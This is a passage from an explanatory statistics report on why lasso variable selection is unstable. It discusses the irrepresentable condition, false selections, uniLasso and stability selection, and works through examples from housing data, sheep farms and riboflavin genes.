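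Two models whose sums of squared errors differ by 1% may be equally useful for prediction, but a sample of 5,000 observations is often large enough to show which is better. In a sample of that size, a variable that lowers the sum of squared errors by 1% when added to a regression has a t-statistic of about 7, which is far beyond chance. The model with the lowest sum of squared errors usually changes from sample to sample only when the competing models are much closer than 1%. In the first sample of the two-variable example, the sums of squared errors for the two one-variable models differ by only 0.04%.

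*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise in the world causes the Rashomon effect because it leads analysts to use simpler models, a larger fraction of which are then about equally good. House values fit this account, since more than half of their variation remains unexplained. The paper also concludes that where there are many good models, some are likely to be simple, whereas Breiman thought that accuracy generally requires complexity. But a simple, accurate model may not be the only one, so an analyst who finds a good short list of variables still can't conclude that the others don't matter.

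Breiman's remedy was to average many competing models. In one application to toxic and non-toxic chemicals, an average of four-variable logistic regressions predicted better and was more stable than a single such regression. But averaging gives up the short list of variables, because models with different sets of four together use more than four.

Other researchers report several models instead of averaging them. Adrian, Soloff and Willett (2024), in *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax*, note that removing a single observation can change the model the lasso selects. In the two-variable example, removing one home typically moves c₂ − ρc₁ by about 0.00006, so the selected set changes only if the sample is already almost on the boundary. Their method combines resampling with a rule that returns every model scoring close to the best, usually a small collection. With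 high probability, this collection shares at least one model with the collection returned after any one observation is removed. This guarantee is weaker than returning the same model each time, but a method can meet it even when two models are practically tied.

*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) collects many near-optimal models with few variables and calculates the share that use each variable. This share resembles a selection frequency, but all the models are fit to the same data. It therefore measures how easily other variables can replace a given one in this sample, and does not account for changes that a new sample would bring.

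### Ten selection methods on 408 sheep farms

Different methods can also select different variables from the same data. Lima, Davies and colleagues (2020), in *Variable selection for inferential models with relatively high-dimensional data*, applied ten methods to a survey of 408 British sheep farms. The outcome was each farm's income from lamb sales per acre in 2017, with a median of £197. The 337 candidate variables described the farmers, their attitudes and how they managed their farms. The researchers wanted to find the most promising variables to test in later trials of ways to raise income, so they cared more about which variables were selected than about the predictions.

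Each method was tuned to minimise its cross-validated error. The table gives the results for six of the ten methods. The elastic net combines the penalties of the lasso and ridge regression. SCAD and MCP are penalties that shrink large coefficients less than the lasso does. Ranking-based selection selects variables that rank near the top in many random subsamples.

| Method | Variables selected | Average absolute error, £ per acre | Cross-validated R² |
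|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking-based selection | 5 | 64.1 | 67% |
| Lasso | 36 | 64.6 | 65% |
| Elastic net | 42 | 64.6 | 65% |
| SCAD | 19 | 65.4 | 65% |
| MCP | 3 | 67.4 | 63% |
| Ridge regression | 335 | 74.8 | 57% |

Sets of 5, 19, 36 and 42 variables predicted income about equally well. Lima and colleagues compared the sets selected by eight methods, leaving out ridge regression and backward stepwise regression, which kept most of the variables and predicted poorly. Only the type of housing system and the number of animals per area of pasture appeared in all eight sets. Two other variables had sizeable coefficients but appeared in only one set each.

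Much of the disagreement, though, is about how many terms to select. The eight methods together selected only 45 different terms, so the lasso's 36 and the elastic net's 42 must have at least 33 in common. A set of three terms will differ from a set of 36 even if it contains the three strongest of them. The study is good evidence that prediction error doesn't determine how many terms to select, but weaker evidence that methods choose different substitutes.

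The two variables that every method selected fit the pattern in the two-variable calculation, where the lasso selects strong variables consistently and weak ones only in some samples. They had the largest effects, and an ordinary regression on them alone had a cross-validated R² of 65%, the same as the lasso with 36 variables. When Lima and colleagues refitted every method to 500 bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement from the 408 farms, the lasso selected both variables in every sample.

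Other results from the bootstrap are harder to interpret. The elastic net selected one variable in 94% of bootstrap samples, while SparseStep, another penalised method, selected it in 10%. About a third of the 24 variables that passed 90% with at least one method were absent from all eight original sets. The lasso selected one of these in 97% of its bootstrap fits but not when fitted to the actual farms. This is probably because a bootstrap sample repeats some farms and omits others, leaving only about 258 different farms on average. Chance covariances are then larger and more of them exceed the penalty, so a high frequency is not strong evidence that a variable matters.

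Lima and colleagues recommend comparing several methods and trusting the variables on which they agree. This helps reveal choices that depend on one method's peculiarities, but it can't replace new data. All ten methods used the same 408 farms, so a chance pattern among those farms could distort all of their results. Some methods are also nearly the same. The lasso and the elastic net, for example, ranked the variables by selection frequency in almost the same order (correlation 0.98). The regression on the 24 frequently selected variables had the best cross-validated R², 70%, but that score is probably too high because the researchers had chosen those variables using every farm, including the ones later left out in cross-validation.

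### The theorem that sparse methods are not stable

*Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) proved that the lasso is not stable, where stability refers to the errors of its predictions. This makes the housing experiment seem puzzling at first, because the accuracy of the lasso's predictions was the one thing that stayed steady across the subsets.

The theorem is about uniform stability. According to *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013), Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced this notion to derive guarantees about how well a method predicts new cases. A method has uniform stability βₙ if removing one of the n observations and refitting never changes the error on a test case by more than βₙ, whatever the n observations are, whichever one is removed and whatever the test case. (Here βₙ is a bound, not a regression coefficient.) For ridge regression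 the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so in a large sample no single observation can change any prediction much.

There is no useful bound for the lasso. The proof relies on duplicated variables, for which the lasso has no unique solution. If two variables are identical and the lasso would give one of them alone a coefficient of 0.5, it can give 0.5 to either or divide it between them in any proportion. Every division gives the same predictions and penalty. Breheny calls an equal split "one possible solution" in the lecture notes on the lasso in *High dimensional data analysis*. Ridge regression has a unique solution because the sum of the squared coefficients is smallest when the total is split equally.

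A small version of the construction goes as follows:

1. A dataset records one characteristic of each home twice, as A and B, and the two columns are identical. Fitted to either column alone, the lasso gives a coefficient of 0.5.
2. Add one more home, with A = 0, B = 4 and an outcome of 0. A coefficient of 0.5 on A and zero on B is now a best solution. It fits the old homes as well as before and predicts the new one perfectly.
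3. Remove the new home. The columns are identical again, so a coefficient of zero on A and 0.5 on B is also a best solution.
4. Use the removed home as the test case. The first model predicts 0, which is correct. The second predicts 0.5 × 4 = 2. The removal of one observation has changed the error from 0 to 2.

Xu and colleagues do this with a whole set of variables and choose the data and the test case to make the final error as large as possible. They show that the lasso's stability bound is at least as large as the worst error the lasso could make with half as many variables on a case whose outcome is zero. This worst error doesn't shrink as the sample grows, because a larger sample can repeat the worst observations.

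In step 3, the first model is still tied for best, so a program that always favoured column A would not change its answer. This gap in the argument is minor, because making B larger than A by a tiny factor for all the old homes breaks the tie in B's favour and leaves the rest of the example almost unchanged.

The steady R² in the housing data is compatible with the theorem because uniform stability is a worst-case property, covering every possible dataset and test case, including a home where two columns that otherwise agree are very different. R² averages the errors over many homes from the same survey. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.95, replacing x₁ with x₂ changes the prediction by 0.104 for a home where x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 0. If the variables are normally distributed, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.32, so a gap of 2 is more than six standard deviations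 and practically never occurs. Averaged over all homes, the replacement leaves the expected squared error unchanged.

Lecture notes from the University of Washington list weaker notions of stability that are closer to what R² measures. One of them, error stability, limits only how much the average error changes when an observation is removed. The lasso can do well by this standard and still fail the uniform one. Xu and colleagues prove in the same paper that the lasso's average error approaches that of the best linear prediction as the sample grows, provided the number of variables is fixed and the penalty falls slowly enough.

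The theorem about the lasso is a special case of a more general result by the same three researchers. In *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) conclude that a method that produces sparse models cannot be uniformly stable, so designers of such methods have to trade sparsity against stability. This does not prove that the selected variables must change from sample to sample, because uniform stability limits only changes in prediction errors. A sparse method can select the same strong variables in nearly every realistic sample and still lack uniform stability because of a dataset that nobody will collect.

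## When the lasso finds the true variables

A selected set can be right or wrong only if some set of variables is the true one. The usual definition starts from a linear model in which the outcome equals

β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + ε

where ε is noise unrelated to the variables and some of the β's are exactly zero. The variables with nonzero coefficients are the relevant ones, and together they make up the true set. A method has selection consistency if the probability that its selected set equals the true set approaches one as the sample grows. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, independently worked out when the lasso has this property.

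### Whether a true set exists

Nobody knows whether house values follow such a model. Meinshausen and Bühlmann define a variable as relevant if it has a nonzero coefficient in the best linear prediction that unlimited data would allow, which doesn't depend on how the values arose. This definition gives a single true set as long as no variable is an exact linear combination of the others.

The true set also depends on which variables the data include. If a survey left out floor area, the number of rooms might become relevant only because it is correlated with floor area.

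The definition also doesn't guarantee that the true set is small. Most recorded characteristics of a home probably have at least a slight relation to its value, so a consistent method with enough data might select all 150. Sparsity is therefore an extra assumption. *Inference for High-Dimensional Sparse Econometric Models* (Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen, 2012) uses a weaker version, in which a small but unknown set of variables approximates the regression well. *The Sparsity and Bias of the Lasso Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* similarly allows the coefficients outside an "ideal model" to be small instead of zero. These versions are more believable for house prices, but they make the distinction between relevant and irrelevant variables less clear, and several small sets of variables may approximate the regression equally well.

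### The irrepresentable condition

Suppose that a sparse true set does exist. Take an irrelevant variable xⱼ, regress it on all the relevant variables, and let aⱼₖ be the coefficient on relevant variable k. The irrepresentable condition is that

|Σₖ aⱼₖ · sign(βₖ)| < 1 for every irrelevant variable j

where sign(βₖ) is +1 or −1. In matrix notation this is |C₂₁C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1, where C₁₁ holds the correlations among the relevant variables, C₂₁ holds those between irrelevant and relevant variables, and β₁ lists the nonzero coefficients. In words, the relevant variables must not reproduce any irrelevant variable too well, counting each contribution as positive or negative according to the sign of that relevant variable's effect on the outcome.

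The limit of 1 follows from the lasso's rule for leaving variables out. Suppose the lasso has selected exactly the relevant variables, with the right signs. The penalty shrinks their coefficients, so each relevant variable still has a covariance of λ · sign(βₖ) with the unexplained part of the outcome. In a large sample, xⱼ is a mixture of the relevant variables plus a remainder unrelated to the outcome, so its covariance with the unexplained part is λ times the sum above. The lasso leaves xⱼ out only if this covariance is at most λ in size, so λ cancels and the sum must be at most 1. If the sum is larger, changing the penalty level or adding data will not help.

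Zhao and Yu proved that, for a fixed list of variables, if the sum stays below 1 by some margin, the lasso finds the true set with probability approaching one, provided that λ falls towards zero more slowly than 1/√n. They also proved that if the sum exceeds 1, this probability does not approach one, even if the analyst could pick the best λ for each sample. Neither result covers a sum of exactly 1.

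Meinshausen and Bühlmann found the same limit while estimating networks of related variables, and named it neighbourhood stability. Unlike agreement between samples, this kind of stability means that, with unlimited data, adding a tiny penalty would leave the set of nonzero coefficients unchanged. They proved that if the sum exceeds 1 for some irrelevant variable, then at the penalty levels that would otherwise give the right answer, the probability that the lasso selects no irrelevant variables goes to zero as the sample grows.

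### An example with three variables

Zhao and Yu give an example in which x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, both have variance 1, and are the only relevant variables. The third variable is

x₃ = (2/3)x₁ + (2/3)x₂ + (1/3)e

where e is unrelated noise with variance 1. The regression of x₃ on the other two has coefficients of 2/3 and 2/3. If the true coefficients of x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 3, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 and the condition fails. If they are −2 and 3, the sum is −2/3 + 2/3 = 0 and the condition holds, although the correlations among the three variables are exactly the same.

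The next table gives the coefficients on x₁, x₂ and x₃ that the lasso would produce with unlimited data.

| λ | True coefficients 2, 3, 0 | True coefficients −2, 3, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0, 0, 0.83 | 0, 0.5, 0 |
| 1.0 | 0, 0.8, 1.8 | −1.0, 2.0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | −1.5, 2.5, 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.7, 2.7, 0.3 | −1.9, 2.9, 0 |

When the signs agree, x₃ enters first, because its covariance with the outcome is 3.33, larger than that of either relevant variable. It then stays in the model as λ shrinks. For any λ below 2/3 its coefficient is 3λ, which reaches zero only when λ does. One unit of x₃ contributes nearly the same amount to the prediction as two thirds of a unit each of x₁ and x₂, but adds only λ to the penalty instead of (4/3)λ, so using a little of x₃ always lowers the sum of the error and the penalty. When the signs differ, x₃ can't replace the two relevant variables, because it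 adds them together and the outcome depends on their difference. The lasso then selects the true set at every λ between 0 and 2.

To see how much the condition matters in ordinary samples, Zhao and Yu generated 100 sets of 32 correlated variables, five of them relevant, with 100 observations each. They drew the noise 1,000 times for each set and checked whether the lasso selected the right variables with the right signs at any λ. It nearly always succeeded when the largest sum was below 0.8, and almost never when the sum was well above 1.3. Between these values, the success rate rose steeply as the sum fell past 1.

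They also drew random correlation matrices to see how often the condition holds. With 32 variables, it held in 83% of the draws when four were relevant, 22% when eight were, and about 1% when 16 were. With 128 variables, 32 of them relevant, it held in fewer than 1%. Real housing variables don't have random correlations, so these percentages are a poor guide to any particular survey, but they show that the condition becomes much harder to meet as the number of relevant variables grows.

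### Coefficients that are too small to find

The condition protects only against selecting irrelevant variables. The lasso finds all the relevant ones only if their coefficients are also large enough. When the number of variables grows with the sample size, Zhao and Yu require the smallest nonzero coefficient to shrink more slowly than 1/√n, the rate at which chance covariances shrink. Meinshausen and Bühlmann show that, under some further assumptions, the lasso misses variables below a similar threshold with probability approaching one, so this kind of requirement is hard to avoid.

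In a housing subset, a typical chance covariance is 0.014, and the largest of 100 is usually near 0.04. λ therefore has to be about 0.04 or more to exclude 100 irrelevant, uncorrelated variables. At that λ, a relevant variable with a standardised coefficient of 0.02 would usually drop out too.

### Unstable selection and wrong selection

The lasso's selection can be unstable when the irrepresentable condition holds and stable when it fails, so instability is not a reliable sign that the condition fails. Mullainathan and Spiess took the changing selected sets in the housing data as such a sign.

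Suppose that x₁ is relevant, x₂ is an irrelevant substitute, and their correlation is 0.95. The sum is 0.95, so the condition holds. It always holds when there is only one relevant variable and no irrelevant variable is perfectly correlated with it. With 5,000 homes, a λ of 0.05 and a true coefficient of 0.10 on x₁, the normal approximation from the earlier two-variable example implies that the lasso selects x₁ alone in about 71% of samples, both variables in 24% and x₂ alone in 5%. Two independent samples give different selected sets 43% of the time. With 50,000 homes and the same λ, the share of samples in which the lasso selects x₁ alone rises to about 96%, so the instability here comes from the limited sample size and disappears as the sample grows.

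In Zhao and Yu's example with coefficients of 2 and 3, by contrast, the lasso at λ = 1 selects x₂ and x₃ in practically every large sample. This set leaves out a relevant variable and includes an irrelevant one. An analyst who split the data into ten parts would not notice the mistake, because every part would give the same set and the stability measure Φ would be 1, its maximum.

The barcode graph alone can't show whether the condition fails. Mullainathan and Spiess may still be right about house prices, because the close correlations that make selection unstable can also break the condition. Suppose three relevant measures of a home's size all raise its value and have correlations of 0.5 with one another. If an irrelevant fourth measure has a correlation of 0.7 with each of them, regressing it on the three gives a coefficient of 0.35 for each. The coefficients sum to 1.05, so the condition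 fails. At a correlation of 0.65, the sum would be 0.975 and the condition would hold. Doing this calculation for the actual survey requires already knowing which variables are relevant and the signs of their coefficients.

The published chart shows that, with about 5,180 homes and the chosen λ, the lasso does not reliably find the true set of housing variables, if there is one, whether or not the condition holds. This conclusion needs no theorem about large samples. If two subsets give different selected sets, at least one of the sets is wrong. A lasso that found the true set in 90% of samples would select identical sets for at least 81% of independent pairs, and the chart shows no such agreement.

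### Why the best λ for prediction selects too many variables

Mullainathan and Spiess chose λ for prediction, which is enough to make the lasso select the wrong variables even when none are correlated. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved this for a case where one variable is relevant and all the others are independent of it and of the outcome. The irrepresentable condition holds easily there, since every sum is zero. Yet at the λ with the lowest true prediction error, the probability of selecting the wrong set approaches one as the sample and the list of variables grow. Cross-validation only estimates this λ, so a more accurate estimate would not solve the problem.

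This happens because, as described earlier, a higher λ also shrinks strong coefficients. With one strong relevant variable and 100 irrelevant ones, all uncorrelated, this shrinkage adds λ² to the expected squared error, and the total error is lowest when λ is about 1.95 times the standard error of a covariance. About 5% of irrelevant variables have chance covariances larger than this λ, so the lasso selects about five of them. In a larger sample, the best λ and the chance covariances shrink in the same proportion, so the lasso still selects about five.

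More relevant variables make the problem worse, because the penalty shrinks each of their coefficients. With ten strong relevant variables, the best λ falls to about 1.18 standard errors, and the lasso selects roughly 24 of the 100 irrelevant variables. The simulation by Han and colleagues had five relevant and 75 irrelevant variables. For those numbers, the same calculation gives 14 false selections, and their cross-validated lasso kept about 12.

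Excluding all 100 irrelevant variables in 95% of samples would require a λ of about 3.5 standard errors. In the example with one relevant variable and 5,000 observations, this would raise the prediction error by only about 0.14% of the noise variance. A method that minimises prediction error will still choose a smaller λ, even though the larger one would usually give the correct set of variables.

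In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009) found the same problem in real measurements. They took data on 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium and shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that the shuffled genes had no real relation to the outcome. The cross-validated lasso still selected 14 of the shuffled genes.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006) propose a higher λ that doesn't depend on prediction error. For 150 variables and 5,180 homes, with a 5% error level, it is about 0.066 on the scale used here, almost five times a typical chance covariance. This λ limits the risk of linking two variables that aren't connected, either directly or through other variables. But nearly all housing variables are connected directly or indirectly, so the guarantee would rule out few false selections.

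### False selections among independent variables

Even with a well-chosen λ, the lasso may not select exactly the relevant variables when there are many of them. *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) reports a simulation with 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent variables, 200 of which had a coefficient of 4. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, so the effects were very strong. Ranking the variables by their least-squares coefficients put all 200 relevant ones first. But as λ fell, the lasso selected its first irrelevant variable after only about 32 relevant ones on average. By the time it had selected all 200, an average of 15% of its selected variables were irrelevant.

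Su and colleagues attribute this to shrinkage. The penalty leaves part of every relevant variable's effect unexplained, and with many relevant variables these unexplained parts add up and act like extra noise. The irrepresentable condition gives a rough estimate of how many false selections result. All the sums are zero in the population, but in a sample each irrelevant variable has small chance correlations with the 200 relevant ones. With q relevant variables, the sum varies around zero with a standard deviation of about √(q/(n − q)), which is 0.5 here. Its absolute value exceeds 1 for about 4.4% of the irrelevant variables, or 35 out of 800. If the lasso selects those 35 along with the 200 relevant variables, 15% of its selections are false, as in the simulation.

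Stronger effects don't help, because λ cancels from the sum just as before. Su and colleagues proved that when the sample grows in proportion to the number of variables, and a fixed share of the variables is relevant, the lasso cannot find most of the relevant ones without a certain share of its selections being false. This is true at every λ, even when the outcome has no noise. The result is consistent with Zhao and Yu's theorems, because those assume that the number of relevant variables is fixed or grows more slowly than the sample.

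The problem is much smaller when few variables are relevant. With 18 relevant variables out of 1,000, 250 observations and no noise, the lasso could recover the exact set in 75% of the simulations. In a housing subset, even 75 relevant variables would give the sum a standard deviation of only 0.12, so chance correlations of this kind almost never break the condition. Substitutes and a low λ are therefore much better explanations for the barcode graph than these correlations.

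### Methods that make other assumptions

Zhao and Yu also attribute the lasso's mistakes to heavy shrinkage, and suggest penalising large coefficients less. The extreme version adds the same penalty for every nonzero coefficient, whatever its size. Su and colleagues proved that this penalty can separate very strong relevant variables from irrelevant ones in their setting, but finding the best model can require searching an enormous number of combinations. Other methods keep the lasso's easier calculation but vary the penalty between variables. The randomised lasso, used with stability selection, varies it at random and can work where the irrepresentable condition fails, if the correlations satisfy a weaker condition and the coefficients are large enough.

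Chatterjee and colleagues use each variable's own relation to the outcome instead. Their method, uniLasso, works as follows:

1. Regress the outcome on each variable separately. For each observation, record the prediction from a regression fitted without that observation.
2. Use these predictions as the variables in a lasso that allows no negative coefficients, and choose λ by cross-validation.
3. Multiply each resulting coefficient by the variable's slope from the separate regression.

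A variable's coefficient therefore either keeps the sign it has when the variable is fitted alone or becomes zero, and variables strongly related to the outcome are shrunk less. Chatterjee and colleagues proved, without assuming the irrepresentable condition, that uniLasso excludes all the irrelevant variables with high probability and estimates the relevant coefficients to within a multiple of λ. They assume instead that each relevant variable's coefficient has the same sign alone as in the full model, and that the irrelevant variables have only small slopes when fitted alone. The relevant variables must also be linearly independent, and the sample must be large enough for the chosen λ.

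The assumption about irrelevant variables is severe when there are substitutes. In Zhao and Yu's example with coefficients of 2 and 3, the irrelevant variable x₃ has a slope of 3.33 on its own, the largest of the three. The theorem doesn't cover this case, and uniLasso would favour x₃ even more than the lasso does, because a strong slope on its own lowers a variable's penalty. The assumption about signs can fail too. In one simulation, x₂ equalled x₁ plus noise, and the true coefficients were 1 on x₁ and −0.5 on x₂. On its own, x₂ had no negative relation to the outcome, so uniLasso left it out, and its prediction error was about twice the lasso's.

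On real data, uniLasso usually predicts about as well as the lasso with fewer variables. *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Biobank-Scale High-Dimensional Omics Data* (2025) reports that for coronary heart disease, uniLasso used less than half as many variables as the lasso, and their test errors differed by 0.001. Chatterjee and colleagues measured stability on the prices of 205 cars by fitting both methods to 50 random samples of two thirds of the cars. The median Jaccard index between selected sets was over 0.80 for uniLasso and 0.60 for the lasso. Smaller sets overlap less by chance, so their size doesn't explain uniLasso's advantage. But any two samples shared about two thirds of their cars, so this test was much easier than one on ten separate housing subsets.

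A shorter and steadier list can still miss most of the relevant variables. In a simulation with 300 observations and 1,000 variables, 100 of them relevant, uniLasso selected about 15 variables on average and the lasso about 54, with similar prediction errors. Even if every selection had been correct, uniLasso would have missed about 85 of the relevant variables and the lasso about 46.

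## Stability selection

An analyst with only one dataset can imitate the housing experiment by fitting the lasso to many random subsets of the data and trusting only the variables it selects repeatedly. Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann first circulated in 2008 and published in 2010, makes this a formal procedure that limits the expected number of wrongly selected variables. It works with any selection method, and their main example is the lasso.

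### The procedure

1. Choose a range of penalty levels, from one high enough to exclude every variable down to some minimum.
2. Draw half of the observations at random, without replacement.
3. Fit the lasso to this half-sample at every penalty level in the range and record which variables it selects at each.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 100 times.
5. Compute each variable's selection frequency at each penalty level.
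6. Keep every variable whose highest frequency, over all the penalty levels, reaches a cutoff π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

Suppose the lasso selects floor area in 97 of 100 half-samples at some λ, and the highest count for number of bathrooms at any λ is 70. The analyst keeps only floor area with a cutoff of 0.9, and both variables with a cutoff of 0.6. There may be no λ at which the lasso selects the same set from the full data.

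Fitting the lasso to 100 half-samples is computationally feasible. When there are more observations than variables, as in the housing data, it takes about 5.5 times as much computing as ten-fold cross-validation.

### The bound on false selections

Let V be the number of irrelevant variables that the procedure keeps. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that, under two assumptions, its expected value satisfies

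E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

where p is the number of candidate variables, π is the cutoff, which has to exceed 0.5, and q is the average number of variables that the lasso selects in a half-sample. A variable counts towards q if the lasso selects it at any λ in the range. The analyst can therefore control q through the lowest λ, for example by stopping each fit once a given number of variables has entered.

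The proof starts from the two assumptions, which imply that the lasso selects any given irrelevant variable in a half-sample with probability at most q/p. Each half-sample shares no observations with the other half of the data, so the probability that the lasso selects the variable in both halves is at most (q/p)².

If the variable's selection frequency reaches 0.9, the lasso missed it in at most 10% of half-samples. Those misses affect at most 20% of the pairs, even if each falls in a different pair, so the lasso selected the variable in both halves of at least 80% of them. For a selection frequency of at least π, this share is at least 2π − 1. Because the share averages at most (q/p)², it reaches 2π − 1 with probability at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1). Adding up these probabilities over at most p irrelevant variables gives the bound.

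For a list of 150 variables, like the one in the housing data, the bound takes these values:

| Variables selected per half-sample (q) | Cutoff 0.6 | Cutoff 0.75 | Cutoff 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 11 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 13.3 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 60 | 120 | 48 | 30 |

With a cutoff of 0.9, an analyst who limits each fit to about 11 variables can expect at most one false selection. If each fit selects 60, the bound rises to 30 false selections, which is nearly useless. Keeping only the variables that the lasso selects in every half-sample would still leave a bound of 24. Two random lists of 60 variables share 24 on average, and the bound matches this overlap because the proof uses only the independence of the two halves.

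A useful guarantee therefore requires a much higher λ than prediction does, which limits how many variables the procedure can select. If each fit selects 11 variables on average, at most 12 can reach a frequency of 0.9, so the procedure must miss some relevant variables if there are more than 12.

Simulations by Han and colleagues show the same trade-off. Only five variables were relevant, but the cross-validated lasso typically kept 17 to 20. With a cutoff of 0.6, stability selection kept 4.6 variables on average when the effects were fairly strong, and fewer than one of these was irrelevant. But it missed about 21% of the relevant variables, and 61% when the effects were weak.

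### Whether the assumptions suit housing data

The first assumption is that the irrelevant variables are exchangeable, which means swapping any of their labels would not change the probability of any pattern of selections. In particular, the lasso must be equally likely to select each one. This holds if the irrelevant variables are independent of one another and of the relevant ones.

The assumption that all irrelevant variables are equally likely to be selected is almost certainly false for housing data. Even if the number of rooms were irrelevant once floor area is known, the lasso would still select it far more often than a variable that records whether the answer to some minor question is missing.

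The bound can then fail badly. Suppose 20 of 150 variables are relevant and the lasso selects 11 in each half-sample: six relevant ones and the same five irrelevant substitutes. The bound at a cutoff of 0.9 is still about one false selection, but the procedure keeps all five substitutes.

The second assumption is that the lasso does no worse than random guessing, meaning it selects at least as large a share of the relevant variables as of the irrelevant ones. This holds easily in the example just given, where the lasso selects 30% of the relevant variables and 4% of the others. It is plausible for housing too, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann note that the bound only becomes somewhat weaker if the assumption fails.

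Most characteristics of a home probably matter at least slightly, so there may also be few irrelevant variables to exclude. In that case, limiting false selections would not help much in identifying which variables matter most.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the bound on two real sets of genetic measurements, for which they invented the outcomes so that they knew the relevant variables. The variables were probably not exchangeable. Even so, the average number of false selections stayed close to or below the intended limit of 2.5. (With the cutoff and the value of q that they report, the formula actually gives 4.)

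In other simulations, the average number of false selections sometimes exceeded the bound. With a bound of 1, *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) reports an average of 0.20 false selections for the lasso, but 1.27 and 4.95 for two related methods that use information about groups of variables. The results also varied widely between types of data. One type produced 12.95 false selections on average, and three others produced fewer than 0.01.

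### The riboflavin experiment

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's best-known illustration uses the bacterial data in which the cross-validated lasso kept 14 shuffled genes. The outcome is the rate at which each of the 115 samples produced riboflavin (vitamin B2). Meinshausen and Bühlmann picked the six unshuffled genes at random from the 200 most strongly associated with the outcome. They shuffled the other 4,082 genes all in the same way to preserve the correlations among them.

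They then compared how clearly the six genes stood out from the shuffled ones as λ fell:

| Method | What the plot tracks | Unshuffled genes that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso on all samples | Coefficients | 3 of 6 |
| Stability selection | Selection frequencies | 4 of 6 |
| Stability selection with the randomised lasso | Selection frequencies | 6 of 6 |

The ordinary lasso could not select all six genes at any λ without also selecting many shuffled ones. Ranking the genes by selection frequency worked better, and the randomised lasso, a variant with random penalties, ranked all six above every shuffled gene.

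This is a single example with one choice of six genes, and it leaves out the main difficulty in the housing data, where one variable can substitute for another, as the number of rooms can for floor area. Shuffling broke the link between the six genes and the other 4,082, so any remaining correlation between the two groups was due to chance, and none of the shuffled genes was a real substitute for a relevant one.

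In larger simulations, Meinshausen and Bühlmann measured how often each method found a given share of the relevant variables before making its first mistake. Stability selection did at least as well as the lasso on every kind of data except data with independent variables, where the two were about equal.

Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard (2014), in *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates*, instead counted how many of the 20 top-ranked variables were relevant. By this measure, stability selection did not consistently beat a single lasso. They suggest this is partly because they ranked the lasso's variables by coefficient size, whereas Meinshausen and Bühlmann had used the order in which variables entered the model as λ fell.

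### The randomised lasso

Ordinary stability selection cannot correct the lasso's selections when the irrepresentable condition fails. If the lasso selects an irrelevant variable in nearly every large sample, it also does so in nearly every half-sample. *2D Stability Selection* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2026) gives an example with 100 observations in which ten irrelevant variables had an average selection frequency of 47% across half-samples, compared with only 56% for four weak relevant variables. A frequency cutoff could hardly separate the two groups.

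The randomised lasso replaces the penalty λ for each variable k with λ/Wₖ, where Wₖ is a random number between α and 1, redrawn for each fit. If α is 0.2, a variable's penalty can be up to five times as high as λ. Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend values of α from 0.2 to 0.8. A single fit with random penalties has no advantage, but over many fits the method less often selects an irrelevant variable whose selection depends on a particular balance of penalties.

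Zhao and Yu's three-variable example shows how this works. There the lasso selects the irrelevant variable x₃ because 2/3 + 2/3 exceeds 1. With random penalties, this sum becomes

W₃ · ((2/3)/W₁ + (2/3)/W₂)

Suppose each W is 1 or 0.4 with equal probability, so each variable's penalty is either λ or 2.5λ. The sum then takes these values:

| Penalty on x₃ | Both others at λ | One at λ, one at 2.5λ | Both others at 2.5λ |
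|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 1.33 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 2.5λ | 0.53 | 0.93 | 1.33 |

The sum is below 1 only when x₃ has the high penalty and at least one of the others does not, which happens in three of the eight equally likely combinations. In a large sample with a small λ, the lasso therefore selects x₁ and x₂ in every fit but x₃ in only about 62%. A cutoff of 0.9 then gives the true set, whereas without random penalties the lasso would select all three variables in every fit.

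Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that stability selection with the randomised lasso can find the true set without the irrepresentable condition. The theorem instead limits how close groups of variables come to being linearly dependent. Take all weighted sums of up to Cs² variables whose squared weights add up to one, where s is the number of relevant variables and C is a constant. If φₘₐₓ is the length of the longest such sum and φₘᵢₙ that of the shortest, the condition is that, for some C,

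φₘₐₓ / φₘᵢₙ^(3/2) < √C / κ

where κ is at least 9. Two nearly identical variables have a difference close to zero, which makes φₘᵢₙ small and the condition harder to meet. Unlike the irrepresentable condition, this one does not depend on which variables are relevant or on the signs of their coefficients.

Under this condition and a high enough cutoff, the procedure excludes every irrelevant variable with high probability, even if λ is too high, and keeps all relevant variables with large enough coefficients. But the theorem's constants make its requirements far too strict for a housing survey. The left side of the condition can't be less than 1, so C has to exceed 81, and the theorem assumes at least seven relevant variables. A coefficient is then large enough only if it exceeds 4,000 times λ. The result is evidence that random penalties can help in principle, but an analyst could not use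 it to justify a particular set of housing variables.

### Complementary pairs

*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) changed how the half-samples are drawn. The analyst repeatedly splits the data at random into two halves and fits the lasso to each. Shah and Samworth recommend 50 of these complementary pairs, which again makes 100 fits.

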